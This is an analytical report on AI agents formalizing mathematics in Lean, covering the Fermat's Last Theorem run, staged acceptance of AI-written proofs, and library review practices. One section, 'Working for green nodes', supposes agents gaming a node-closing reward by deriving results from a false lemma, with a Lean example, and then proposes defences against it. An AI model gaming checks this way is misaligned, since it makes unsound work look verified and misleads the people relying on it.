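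### What was Buzzard's verdict?

Buzzard wrote on Xena that, mathematically, the result "tells us essentially nothing". He had already said publicly that he was 99.9 percent sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most number theorists were even surer. As far as he could tell, the agents had faithfully followed the early literature without adding to it.

He was much more excited about what it suggests for other theorems. If agents can formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in eleven days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as it appears. This would make refereeing less painful and show exactly what papers assume when they rely on results "known to the experts". He has worried for some time about the state of the literature in his own field, and machine checking could show whether that worry is justified.

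The work doesn't provide the additions to Mathlib or the guide to the modern proof that he promised his funders. Anthropic supplied web pages, which he found easier to explore than the code, but they describe the 1995 proof.

#### Why can't the proof go into Mathlib?

About two weeks after the run, somebody asked Claude how its proof compared with Buzzard's project and what might keep it out of Mathlib. Anthropic published parts of the answer, which is unusually frank for a company writing about its own product. Most of the figures in it describe public files, so others can check them.

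The agents proved only as much of Ribet's, Wiles's and Mazur's theorems as they needed, so the formalized theorems are narrower than their names suggest. They also defined properties such as modularity in terms of a particular equation for a curve, although the same curve can have many equations. The project's documentation warns against citing these nodes as formalizations of the general theorems. These limits matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a proved node called "Ribet" elsewhere, but they don't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement doesn't mention curves.

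The code also contains many duplicates. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another proof file, and agents redeclared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. In addition to the graph's 29,511 theorems, the proofs contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, or about 18 per theorem. Prove2Me's design probably contributed to the duplication, because these helpers are local to their files and have no cards, so an agent who searched the platform for one wouldn't have found it.

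The proof also takes a lot of work to maintain. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean and the matching Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 cores. In a statement to Anthropic for the announcement, Buzzard cited the proof's many layers as evidence that AI-written formal proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon". That is true in the sense that thousands of lemmas by different agents fit together, but anyone who wanted to keep using those lemmas for years would have a lot of repairs to make.

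Mathlib's reviewers couldn't easily take on this much code. In mid-2026 they already had more than 2,600 contributions waiting, and the library requires contributors to understand everything an AI system writes for them. Claude suggested that people could instead write general versions of the most useful parts, using the agents' files as a reference.

### Did the graph make the difference?

The graph helped the agents coordinate. On day 9, they had all sixteen steps of one part in place while a foundational result those steps depended on was still open. On day 10, the platform accepted a 7,300-line proof by one agent, and four minutes later another agent's card, which depended on that proof, closed as well. Anthropic says that Claude chose most of the published excerpts and that many come from important moments, so they don't show how often the agents ignored or misread the graph. Still,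 dozens of agents probably couldn't have built 29,511 interlocking theorems without some shared record of which statements were open.

It is less clear that the graph is why this run succeeded when earlier ones had failed. DAPLab, which blames the earlier failures on the lack of a shared graph, calls the Fermat result evidence that agents' environment matters "as much as the models themselves". But the group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and one successful run can't support that comparison.

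Prove2Me also gave the agents faster compilation and a search tool, and the harness was new. The successful run had a head start too, because it reused code from the failed attempts. Anthropic reports that this code makes up about 7 percent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. That is roughly 735,000 lines. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed, how long they lasted or which models they used.

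The platform's smaller projects have the same problem. Chen and colleagues report that in one of them, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for learning from repeated choices) in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines of Lean. An earlier project without Prove2Me used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 of computing to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook in a week. But the newer project also had newer models, and its cost is the price of the subscriptions, which may be far less than the cost of the computing behind them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of a better platform. They leave for future work a test that keeps the model fixed and changes only the platform.

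LEAP's comparison of graphs and trees, described in the previous section, was better controlled than the Fermat run and found that sharing lemmas helped on competition problems. Sharing probably helps even more in a project where thousands of lemmas depend on one another. The Fermat run is consistent with this but didn't test it.

### The Stacks Project

On 4 November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports about 16 million lines of code, more than the Fermat proof but slightly less than the 17 million that Hindustan Times reports for the Riemann hypothesis later that month. The public dependency graph uses different colours for arrows found in the Lean code, in the original text, or in both, so readers can see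 where the formal proofs depart from the written ones. Lean checks all the proofs, but Axiom Math separates the part of the library that people have checked against the text from the part written by AI agents that still awaits this review. 知识引力场 (2026), in *AI写出1600万行数学代码*, a short post on the Chinese news site Sina, puts the closely reviewed share at about 0.2 percent, which needs confirmation from a better source. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, quotes only Axiom's staff on the result and mentions no outside check. The code is public, so other people can confirm that it compiles, but this would establish less than it did for Fermat's Last Theorem, where readers cared about one short statement. People will want to cite thousands of statements from the Stacks Project, and compiling the code doesn't show that each one means what the text says.

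## Can the graph support accepting AI-written steps in stages?

A staged policy trusts a contribution more, and permits more uses of it, as it passes successive checks, instead of accepting or rejecting it once. Axiom Math follows a simple form of this policy by dividing its library into a part that people have checked and a part that awaits review. Both parts compile, but the checked part deserves more trust.

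### A policy with six stages

The policy in this table combines practices that different projects already follow, but it doesn't describe the rules of any one project.

| Stage | Test | Who decides | What others may do | What revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planned | The node has an English statement and a list of expected prerequisites. | The people who maintain the plan | Write the Lean statement | A change of plan |
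| 2. Statement approved | The Lean statement compiles, matches the English one and seems true. | A reader who didn't write it | Try to prove it, or use it as an open node in other proofs | A disproof, or a change to the statement or to a project definition it uses |
| 3. Proved from open nodes | Lean accepts the proof with the open nodes as explicit assumptions and no other gaps. | A program | Build on it, if their results list the same open nodes | A disproof of a node that the proof uses directly, or a change to its statement |
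| 4. Fully proved | No gaps remain in the proof or its prerequisites, and there are no extra axioms. | A program | Use it anywhere in the project without conditions | An edit or software update that breaks a proof |
| 5. Independently rechecked | Somebody else rebuilds the proof, and a second kernel accepts it. | A person who didn't contribute it | Cite it in papers and other projects | A flaw in the checkers |
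| 6. In a reviewed library | It meets the library's standards of generality and style. | The library's maintainers | Rely on the maintainers to keep it working | The maintainers replace or remove it |

A definition has no proof, so it skips stage 3. It needs an especially careful reader at stage 2, because a mistake in it changes the meaning of every statement that mentions it.

Leanblueprint can already show most of these stages. An unmarked item is planned, a green background means stage 3, dark green means stage 4, and `\mathlibok` means stage 6. But it has no colour for a statement that somebody has read or a proof that an outsider has rechecked. The green border means only that the statement exists in Lean.

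A project could add the missing marks by recording who approved each statement and which version they read. A program could then withdraw the approval whenever the Lean statement or one of the project's own definitions it depends on changed. Tracking Mathlib's definitions too would be safer, but routine Mathlib updates would then make readers recheck statements whose meaning had not changed.

### One lemma from plan to library

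Suppose a project wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and that Mathlib contains primes and factorials but neither of the lemmas below. An AI agent proposes a plan with two lemmas. Factor says that every natural number has a prime divisor, and Larger Prime says that for every n there is a prime greater than n. The agent also writes them in Lean:

```lean
theorem prime_factor (m : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ m := sorry
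theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := sorry
```

A mathematician compares both statements with the English and approves them. They match, but Factor is false because 1 has no prime divisor. The mathematician misses this because the English sentence contains the same mistake.

The agent then proves Larger Prime by Euclid's argument. By Factor, n! + 1 has a prime divisor p. If p were at most n, it would also divide n!, so it would divide the difference, 1. No prime divides 1, so p is greater than n. A program checks and accepts this proof with Factor as an explicit assumption. Larger Prime is now at stage 3, with Factor listed as its open node. A volunteer derives the main theorem from Larger Prime, and the theorem also reaches stage 3 with Factor listed as open.

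A second agent tries to prove Factor, notices the problem with 1, and submits a Lean proof that Factor is false. This affects the three nodes differently:

- Factor loses its approval and goes back to stage 1.
- Larger Prime falls to stage 2. Its proof relied on a false assumption, but nothing is wrong with its statement.
- The main theorem stays at stage 3, because its proof uses only the statement of Larger Prime. Its list of open nodes now contains Larger Prime instead of Factor.

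Somebody corrects Factor by excluding 1, and a reader approves the new version:

```lean
theorem prime_factor (m : ℕ) (hm : m ≠ 1) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ m := sorry
```

The old proof of Larger Prime no longer compiles, because it must now show that n! + 1 isn't 1. This takes one more line, since n! is at least 1. The program accepts the repaired proof, and nobody has to reread the statement of Larger Prime or change the proof of the main theorem.

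When someone proves the corrected Factor, all three nodes become fully proved at once. An outsider then rebuilds the project and runs a second kernel, which moves the three nodes to stage 5. The team then offers Larger Prime to a library. The maintainers might accept it, ask for a more general version, or decide that the library doesn't need it. If they refuse, the lemma stays at stage 5 and people can still cite it.

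### What does this offer over a single verdict?

A referee who has to give one verdict on an argument they can't follow can reject it, trust it or delay. The referees of the Kepler proof spent years on it and could not certify all of it. Under a staged policy, referees can leave an unfamiliar argument open without rejecting it. If its statement is clear, other people can use the statement as an explicit assumption while somebody formalizes the proof. Once Lean has accepted the proof, the referee can know that it is valid without following the argument.

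Reviewers can also use the stages to see what they need to check. In the discussion Rute started about unsolved problems, Elliot Glazer pointed out that a referee might be "reasonably confused" about what still needs checking in a paper that leaves a technical lemma to Lean. Under this policy, the referee would read the lemma's statement and the definitions it uses, and could leave checking the proof to the programs.

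Two groups can also treat the same proof differently without contradicting each other. The AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has reached stage 5, because Buzzard rebuilt it and, according to Anthropic, a second kernel accepted it. It is still far from stage 6. Buzzard checked whether the proof is correct, while Mathlib's reviewers would also ask whether the code is general enough and whether they could maintain it.

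A drawback of leaving steps open is that nobody has to reject them. A doubtful lemma can gain dependents for months, and people may come to treat it as established because so much relies on it. A project could limit this by not letting a node have many dependents until a second reader has approved its statement.

### How do existing libraries decide?

#### Mathlib

Mathlib has a long-established review process for stage 6. According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, the main version must compile and may never contain a `sorry`. Anyone can comment on a proposed contribution, and a designated reviewer can recommend it, but only a maintainer can give final approval. Maintainers also consider whether they know the subject well enough to look after the code. If they don't, they suggest keeping it in a separate library that builds on Mathlib.

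The review covers much more than correctness. *Mathlib's values*, from the Lean community, requires a human-readable comment on every definition, partly so that people with no coding experience beyond LaTeX can use the library.

Mathlib allows AI tools, but contributors have to say which ones they used and how, because AI systems make different mistakes from people and reviewers want to know what to look for. Contributors must also understand the code and be able to vouch for it. The Lean community warns that a contribution may otherwise have negative value, because it leaves the real work to the reviewers. According to the guidance, AI-written code was still far below the library's standards in March 2026. Agents have improved since then, but the Fermat proof they wrote in August had narrowly stated theorems and hundreds of copies of one lemma, so that assessment probably still holds.

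Human review has become a bottleneck. Just under 2,000 contributions to Mathlib were open in September 2025, and more than 2,600 were open by mid-2026. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, agree that review is holding back the library's growth. Reviewers have to judge whether a contribution follows Mathlib's conventions and is worth including, which the kernel can't do. The *MathlibPR* benchmark, built from real Mathlib contributions, is meant to test whether language models can help with that judgement.

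#### Lean Pool and merely-true

Another response is to put AI-written work in a separate library. The blogger thequantummilkman discusses a proposal for one by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. The library would be called merely-true and, as the name suggests, would have much lower standards than Mathlib.

The project description *lean-pool* places Lean Pool between the two. To be accepted, a project must build without warnings, pass Mathlib's automatic style checks, contain no `sorry`, and use only the three standard axioms. A language model then reviews the project's fit and significance, but no rule requires a person to read the statements. Vasily Ilin, one of Lean Pool's two founders, writes in *Lean Pool* (2026) that this is because AI systems can now produce mathematical arguments faster than mathematicians can read them.

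Lean Pool also keeps accepted projects working with the latest version of Mathlib, which is one of the main benefits of stage 6. It therefore offers maintenance without human review, a combination that the six stages don't include.

Lean Pool has grown quickly. An earlier copy of its page lists 129 projects with about 900,000 lines of Lean, and a later one lists 406 projects with almost 14.9 million. Average project size rose from about 7,000 lines to about 37,000. Human reviewers could hardly have read that much new code between the two copies, but the growth is not evidence either way about whether the statements are right.

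#### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is a library that only AI systems may write. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it with academic and industry partners. People write and review the roadmaps that set out what to formalize. AI systems write the code and review each other's contributions, using rubrics that people write.

Under the rubrics, AI reviewers must be adversarial and look for statements that don't mean what they should or are vacuously true, and for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which presumably means moving a difficulty elsewhere without resolving it. A reviewer can approve a contribution, ask for changes or block it. The project is also building a way to compare the quality of reviews, using human and AI judges.

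Tau Ceti already restricts how code may be used based on which checks it has passed. Its newest code has passed review and automatic tests, but other projects may depend only on tagged versions that have also had a security audit. A lemma can therefore be in the library before other projects are allowed to build on it.

The maintainers say that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but they expect trust to grow as people prove more theorems from the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. This is a sensible addition to the six stages, because a definition that supports many known results is less likely to be wrong. However, the strength of this evidence depends on which results are proved. If a library defined "prime" so that 1 counted as a prime, many facts about primes could still be proved, and the mistake would show up only when somebody needed unique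 factorization.

| Project | Who checks the meaning of statements? | Who or what reviews the proofs? | Can it hold open nodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove2Me | A person confirms the goal, its definitions and the milestones | Lean | Yes |
| Lean Pool | Nobody has to, though a language model reviews each project | Automatic checks | No |
| Tau Ceti | AI reviewers, following roadmaps that people have reviewed | Automatic checks and AI reviewers | No |
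| Mathlib | Human reviewers and maintainers | Automatic checks and human reviewers | No |

#### Does fast formalization make the middle stages pointless?

Three of these four projects do not support stage 3. Lean Pool accepts only completed projects. Tau Ceti forbids contributors to submit a change that relies on another still under review, so prerequisites must be accepted first. If agents can finish Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a status for proofs that rest on open lemmas may be unnecessary.

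This is right for small results. An agent that can prove both Factor and Larger Prime within an hour may as well submit them together, and the project then needs only three stages: an approved statement, a full proof and a library review. But throughout those eleven days, Anthropic's agents relied on conditional proofs on Prove2Me, which hosts work in progress. Lean Pool and Tau Ceti hold only finished work. Stage 3 is therefore useful while a proof is being developed, but has little use in a library.

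Some nodes also stay open for reasons unrelated to speed. Buzzard plans to leave Mazur's theorem open because his project is about what follows from it, and mathematicians often prove results that depend on a conjecture. Faster agents shorten stage 3 but not stages 2 and 6, which depend on people reading.

#### Can people read enough statements?

The final proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. At an illustrative five minutes per statement, one person would need about 2,460 hours to read them all, which is more than a year of full-time work. A policy that required someone to read every statement would move the bottleneck from proofs to statements.

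Prove2Me avoids the problem by limiting what people have to read. Chen and colleagues describe a "captain" who proposes a project and must confirm each of its core statements individually, and a moderator who reviews the project before it opens. The project on the Sensitivity Conjecture had only four milestones.

The six-stage policy can make a similar exception. An agent could use unapproved lemmas within its own branch, as long as nobody else built on them. If one turned out to be false, only that agent's work would be affected. After Lean accepted the whole branch, a person would need to read one of these lemmas only if someone wanted to use it elsewhere.

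This makes the reading manageable for a single theorem. It doesn't help much with a library or a reference work, where people may want to use any of the statements. In the same discussion, Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Joseph Myers added that a definition may have enough supporting lemmas to show it is right but too few to make it convenient to use. So stage 6 requires expert time even when stage 2 went well.

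### Which gaps do agents choose to fill?

The policy assumes that agents will work on nodes that are ready for them. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied what agents do when nobody tells them where to work. They took more than 6,000 changes that people had saved in nine Lean projects, including Buzzard's Fermat project and the Freiman–Ruzsa project. For each change, they gave an agent the project as it stood just before, hid everything later, and asked it to "take the next step". They then compared the agent's edits with the person's.

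The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Codex with GPT-5.2. The study uses "definition" for any named piece of Lean code, including lemmas and theorems.

| | People | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified definitions that contained a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Median size of a modification, in characters | 20 | 149.5 | 84 | 103 |
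| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |
| Edited definitions with no link to another one edited at the same time | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |

People usually made small changes to several connected definitions, and often deleted code. Agents mostly wrote a larger block of proof into one gap without changing anything around it.

The agents may also have filled gaps too early. Of the unfinished definitions they chose, between 25 percent (Codex) and 48 percent (Claude) later got a new statement in the real project. People sometimes leave a `sorry` because they expect the statement to change or know it is false, so an agent that tries to fill every `sorry` can waste work. However, Gyevnár and DeDeo don't report how often statements changed among the gaps the agents left alone, so the figures don't show that the agents chose badly. Some changes may also have been cosmetic, since the study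 compared the text of statements.

Stage 2 would deal with part of this problem. If agents could work only on statements that a reader had approved, a `sorry` left as a reminder would stay off their list. Leanblueprint's `\notready` does the same for items that aren't in Lean yet. But readers can approve a statement that later has to change, as happened with Factor.

The agents also tended to avoid the middle of the dependency graph. Compared with people, they preferred definitions near the bottom, which rely on little else in the project, or near the main theorems. This finding is less secure than the one about `sorry` because Gyevnár and DeDeo couldn't compile every version of every project, so they used a program to estimate the arrows from the text. The program found only 61 percent of the real arrows when they tested it against Lean.

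The agents' preferences may partly reflect the prompt, too. Anyone told only to "take the next step" could reasonably start with the marked gaps. All three models also now have successors. A project with a blueprint can tell an agent which node to prove, so the study is most relevant to projects that let agents choose.

#### Working for green nodes

An agent that is drawn to gaps may also be drawn to the easiest way of closing them, especially if somebody rewards it for the number of nodes it turns green. The false version of Factor makes this very easy. Applied to 1, it gives a prime that divides 1, which is a contradiction, and in Lean's logic a contradiction proves anything:

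```lean
theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, h⟩ := prime_factor 1
  exact absurd (Nat.dvd_one.mp h) hp.ne_one
```

This is a valid conditional proof of Larger Prime, so it would reach stage 3. The same trick would work for every other lemma that may use Factor. When somebody corrects Factor, this proof has to be thrown away, whereas Euclid's argument needs one more line.

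The simplest protection is to give no lasting credit before stage 4. A program can also try to derive a contradiction from the open nodes that a proof assumes. This would have shown immediately that Factor was false, but it can miss false assumptions that are much harder to refute.

Contributors can also collect green nodes without any false lemmas, by splitting one easy lemma into ten or proposing a statement that is weaker than the plan needs. Chen and colleagues award credit on Prove2Me for closing open theorems and for proposing statements that other proofs later import. The second kind of credit rewards useful lemmas, but people could also earn it by importing each other's trivial ones. Real money would make this more tempting. Niels Voss recalls in Rute's discussion that when somebody proposed paying rewards for Lean proofs in 2024, Mario Carneiro pointed out that this would encourage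 people to find and abuse exploits. A project that pays for contributions should therefore pay for nodes that a reader approved in advance, and use the stronger checks from stage 5 before paying.

#### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

A lemma can reach stage 5 even if no person has followed its proof. Many mathematicians object to this because they value a proof for the understanding it gives as well as for its conclusion. Gyevnár and DeDeo connect this objection to their results. They expect a proof's main ideas to appear in the graph's middle lemmas, which the agents tended to leave to people.

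Tau Ceti's maintainers accept the objection and limit their aim to a correct library that others can reuse. They leave curation and clarity to human-written libraries such as Mathlib. They won't submit Tau Ceti's code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it. This division of work is much like the one between stages 5 and 6.

The division seems right for deciding what people may rely on, since a valid proof of Larger Prime supports the main theorem whether or not anyone has read it. Understanding the proof helps when something changes. Anyone who knows Euclid's argument can see at once how to repair the proof after the correction to Factor, and could use the idea to prove a similar result. The danger is that agents will take thousands of results to stage 5 and nobody will have the time or incentive to take them further.

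### What happens without a kernel?

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) proposes similar graphs for research outside mathematics. Ma argues that AI has made it easy to write a plausible paper, while checking one still takes a long time, partly because each reviewer has to work out from the prose which claims depend on which evidence. An author could save every reviewer time by recording this structure in a "blueprint" published with the paper.

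Ma's nodes include claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and authors connect them with arrows such as "supports" and "contradicts". Each kind of node has its own series of statuses. A claim goes from "draft" to "stated" to "supported", and evidence goes from "missing" to "cited" to "verified".

Suppose a team claims that a fertilizer raises wheat yields. The claim has arrows from a field trial and from the assumption that the treated and untreated plots had similar soil, so the team marks it "supported". A reviewer who doubts this can attach a "risk" node, for example that the treated plots were closer to a river. The team can answer with soil measurements, or move the claim back to "stated" until it has some.

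Ma's prototype runs about a dozen automatic checks on the graph. For example, it warns the author if a claim marked as supported has nothing supporting it, or if a set of claims support each other in a circle. These are only warnings, because the program can't check the content of the claims, such as whether the soils were similar.

Ma writes that a "proved" status in leanblueprint is a fact because the kernel decides it, whereas a status in the new graphs is the author's assertion. This overstates the case for leanblueprint, because an author also types `\leanok`. But anyone can settle a dispute about `\leanok` by compiling the code, while people who have all read the same evidence can still disagree about the fertilizer.

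The middle stages of the policy therefore don't carry over. If Factor is true and Lean has accepted the proof of Larger Prime from it, Larger Prime is certainly true. But even if the field trial was accurate and the soils were similar, the fertilizer might do nothing in a drier year. New evidence can also weaken such a claim without disproving any of its original supports, which never happens to a theorem. The closest equivalent to "fully proved" would be a claim whose supports everyone currently accepts, and a mark for that would record a judgement at a particular time.

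Other parts of the policy would still be useful. A reader can approve the wording of a claim before anyone argues about the evidence, and another laboratory can repeat the trial. If the trial turns out to be faulty, the arrows show which other claims to reconsider. That could help a lot in fields where papers keep citing retracted work.

But a project can accept AI-written proofs from strangers mainly because programs can make the decisions at stages 3 and 4. Without a kernel, those decisions go back to human reviewers, whose time is already scarce. Ma acknowledges that nobody has fully tested whether the graphs would reduce reviewers' work, and that authors can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large node. Ma also expects AI agents to do much of the graph-building, which would make a plausible but misleading graph about as easy to produce as a plausible but misleading paper.
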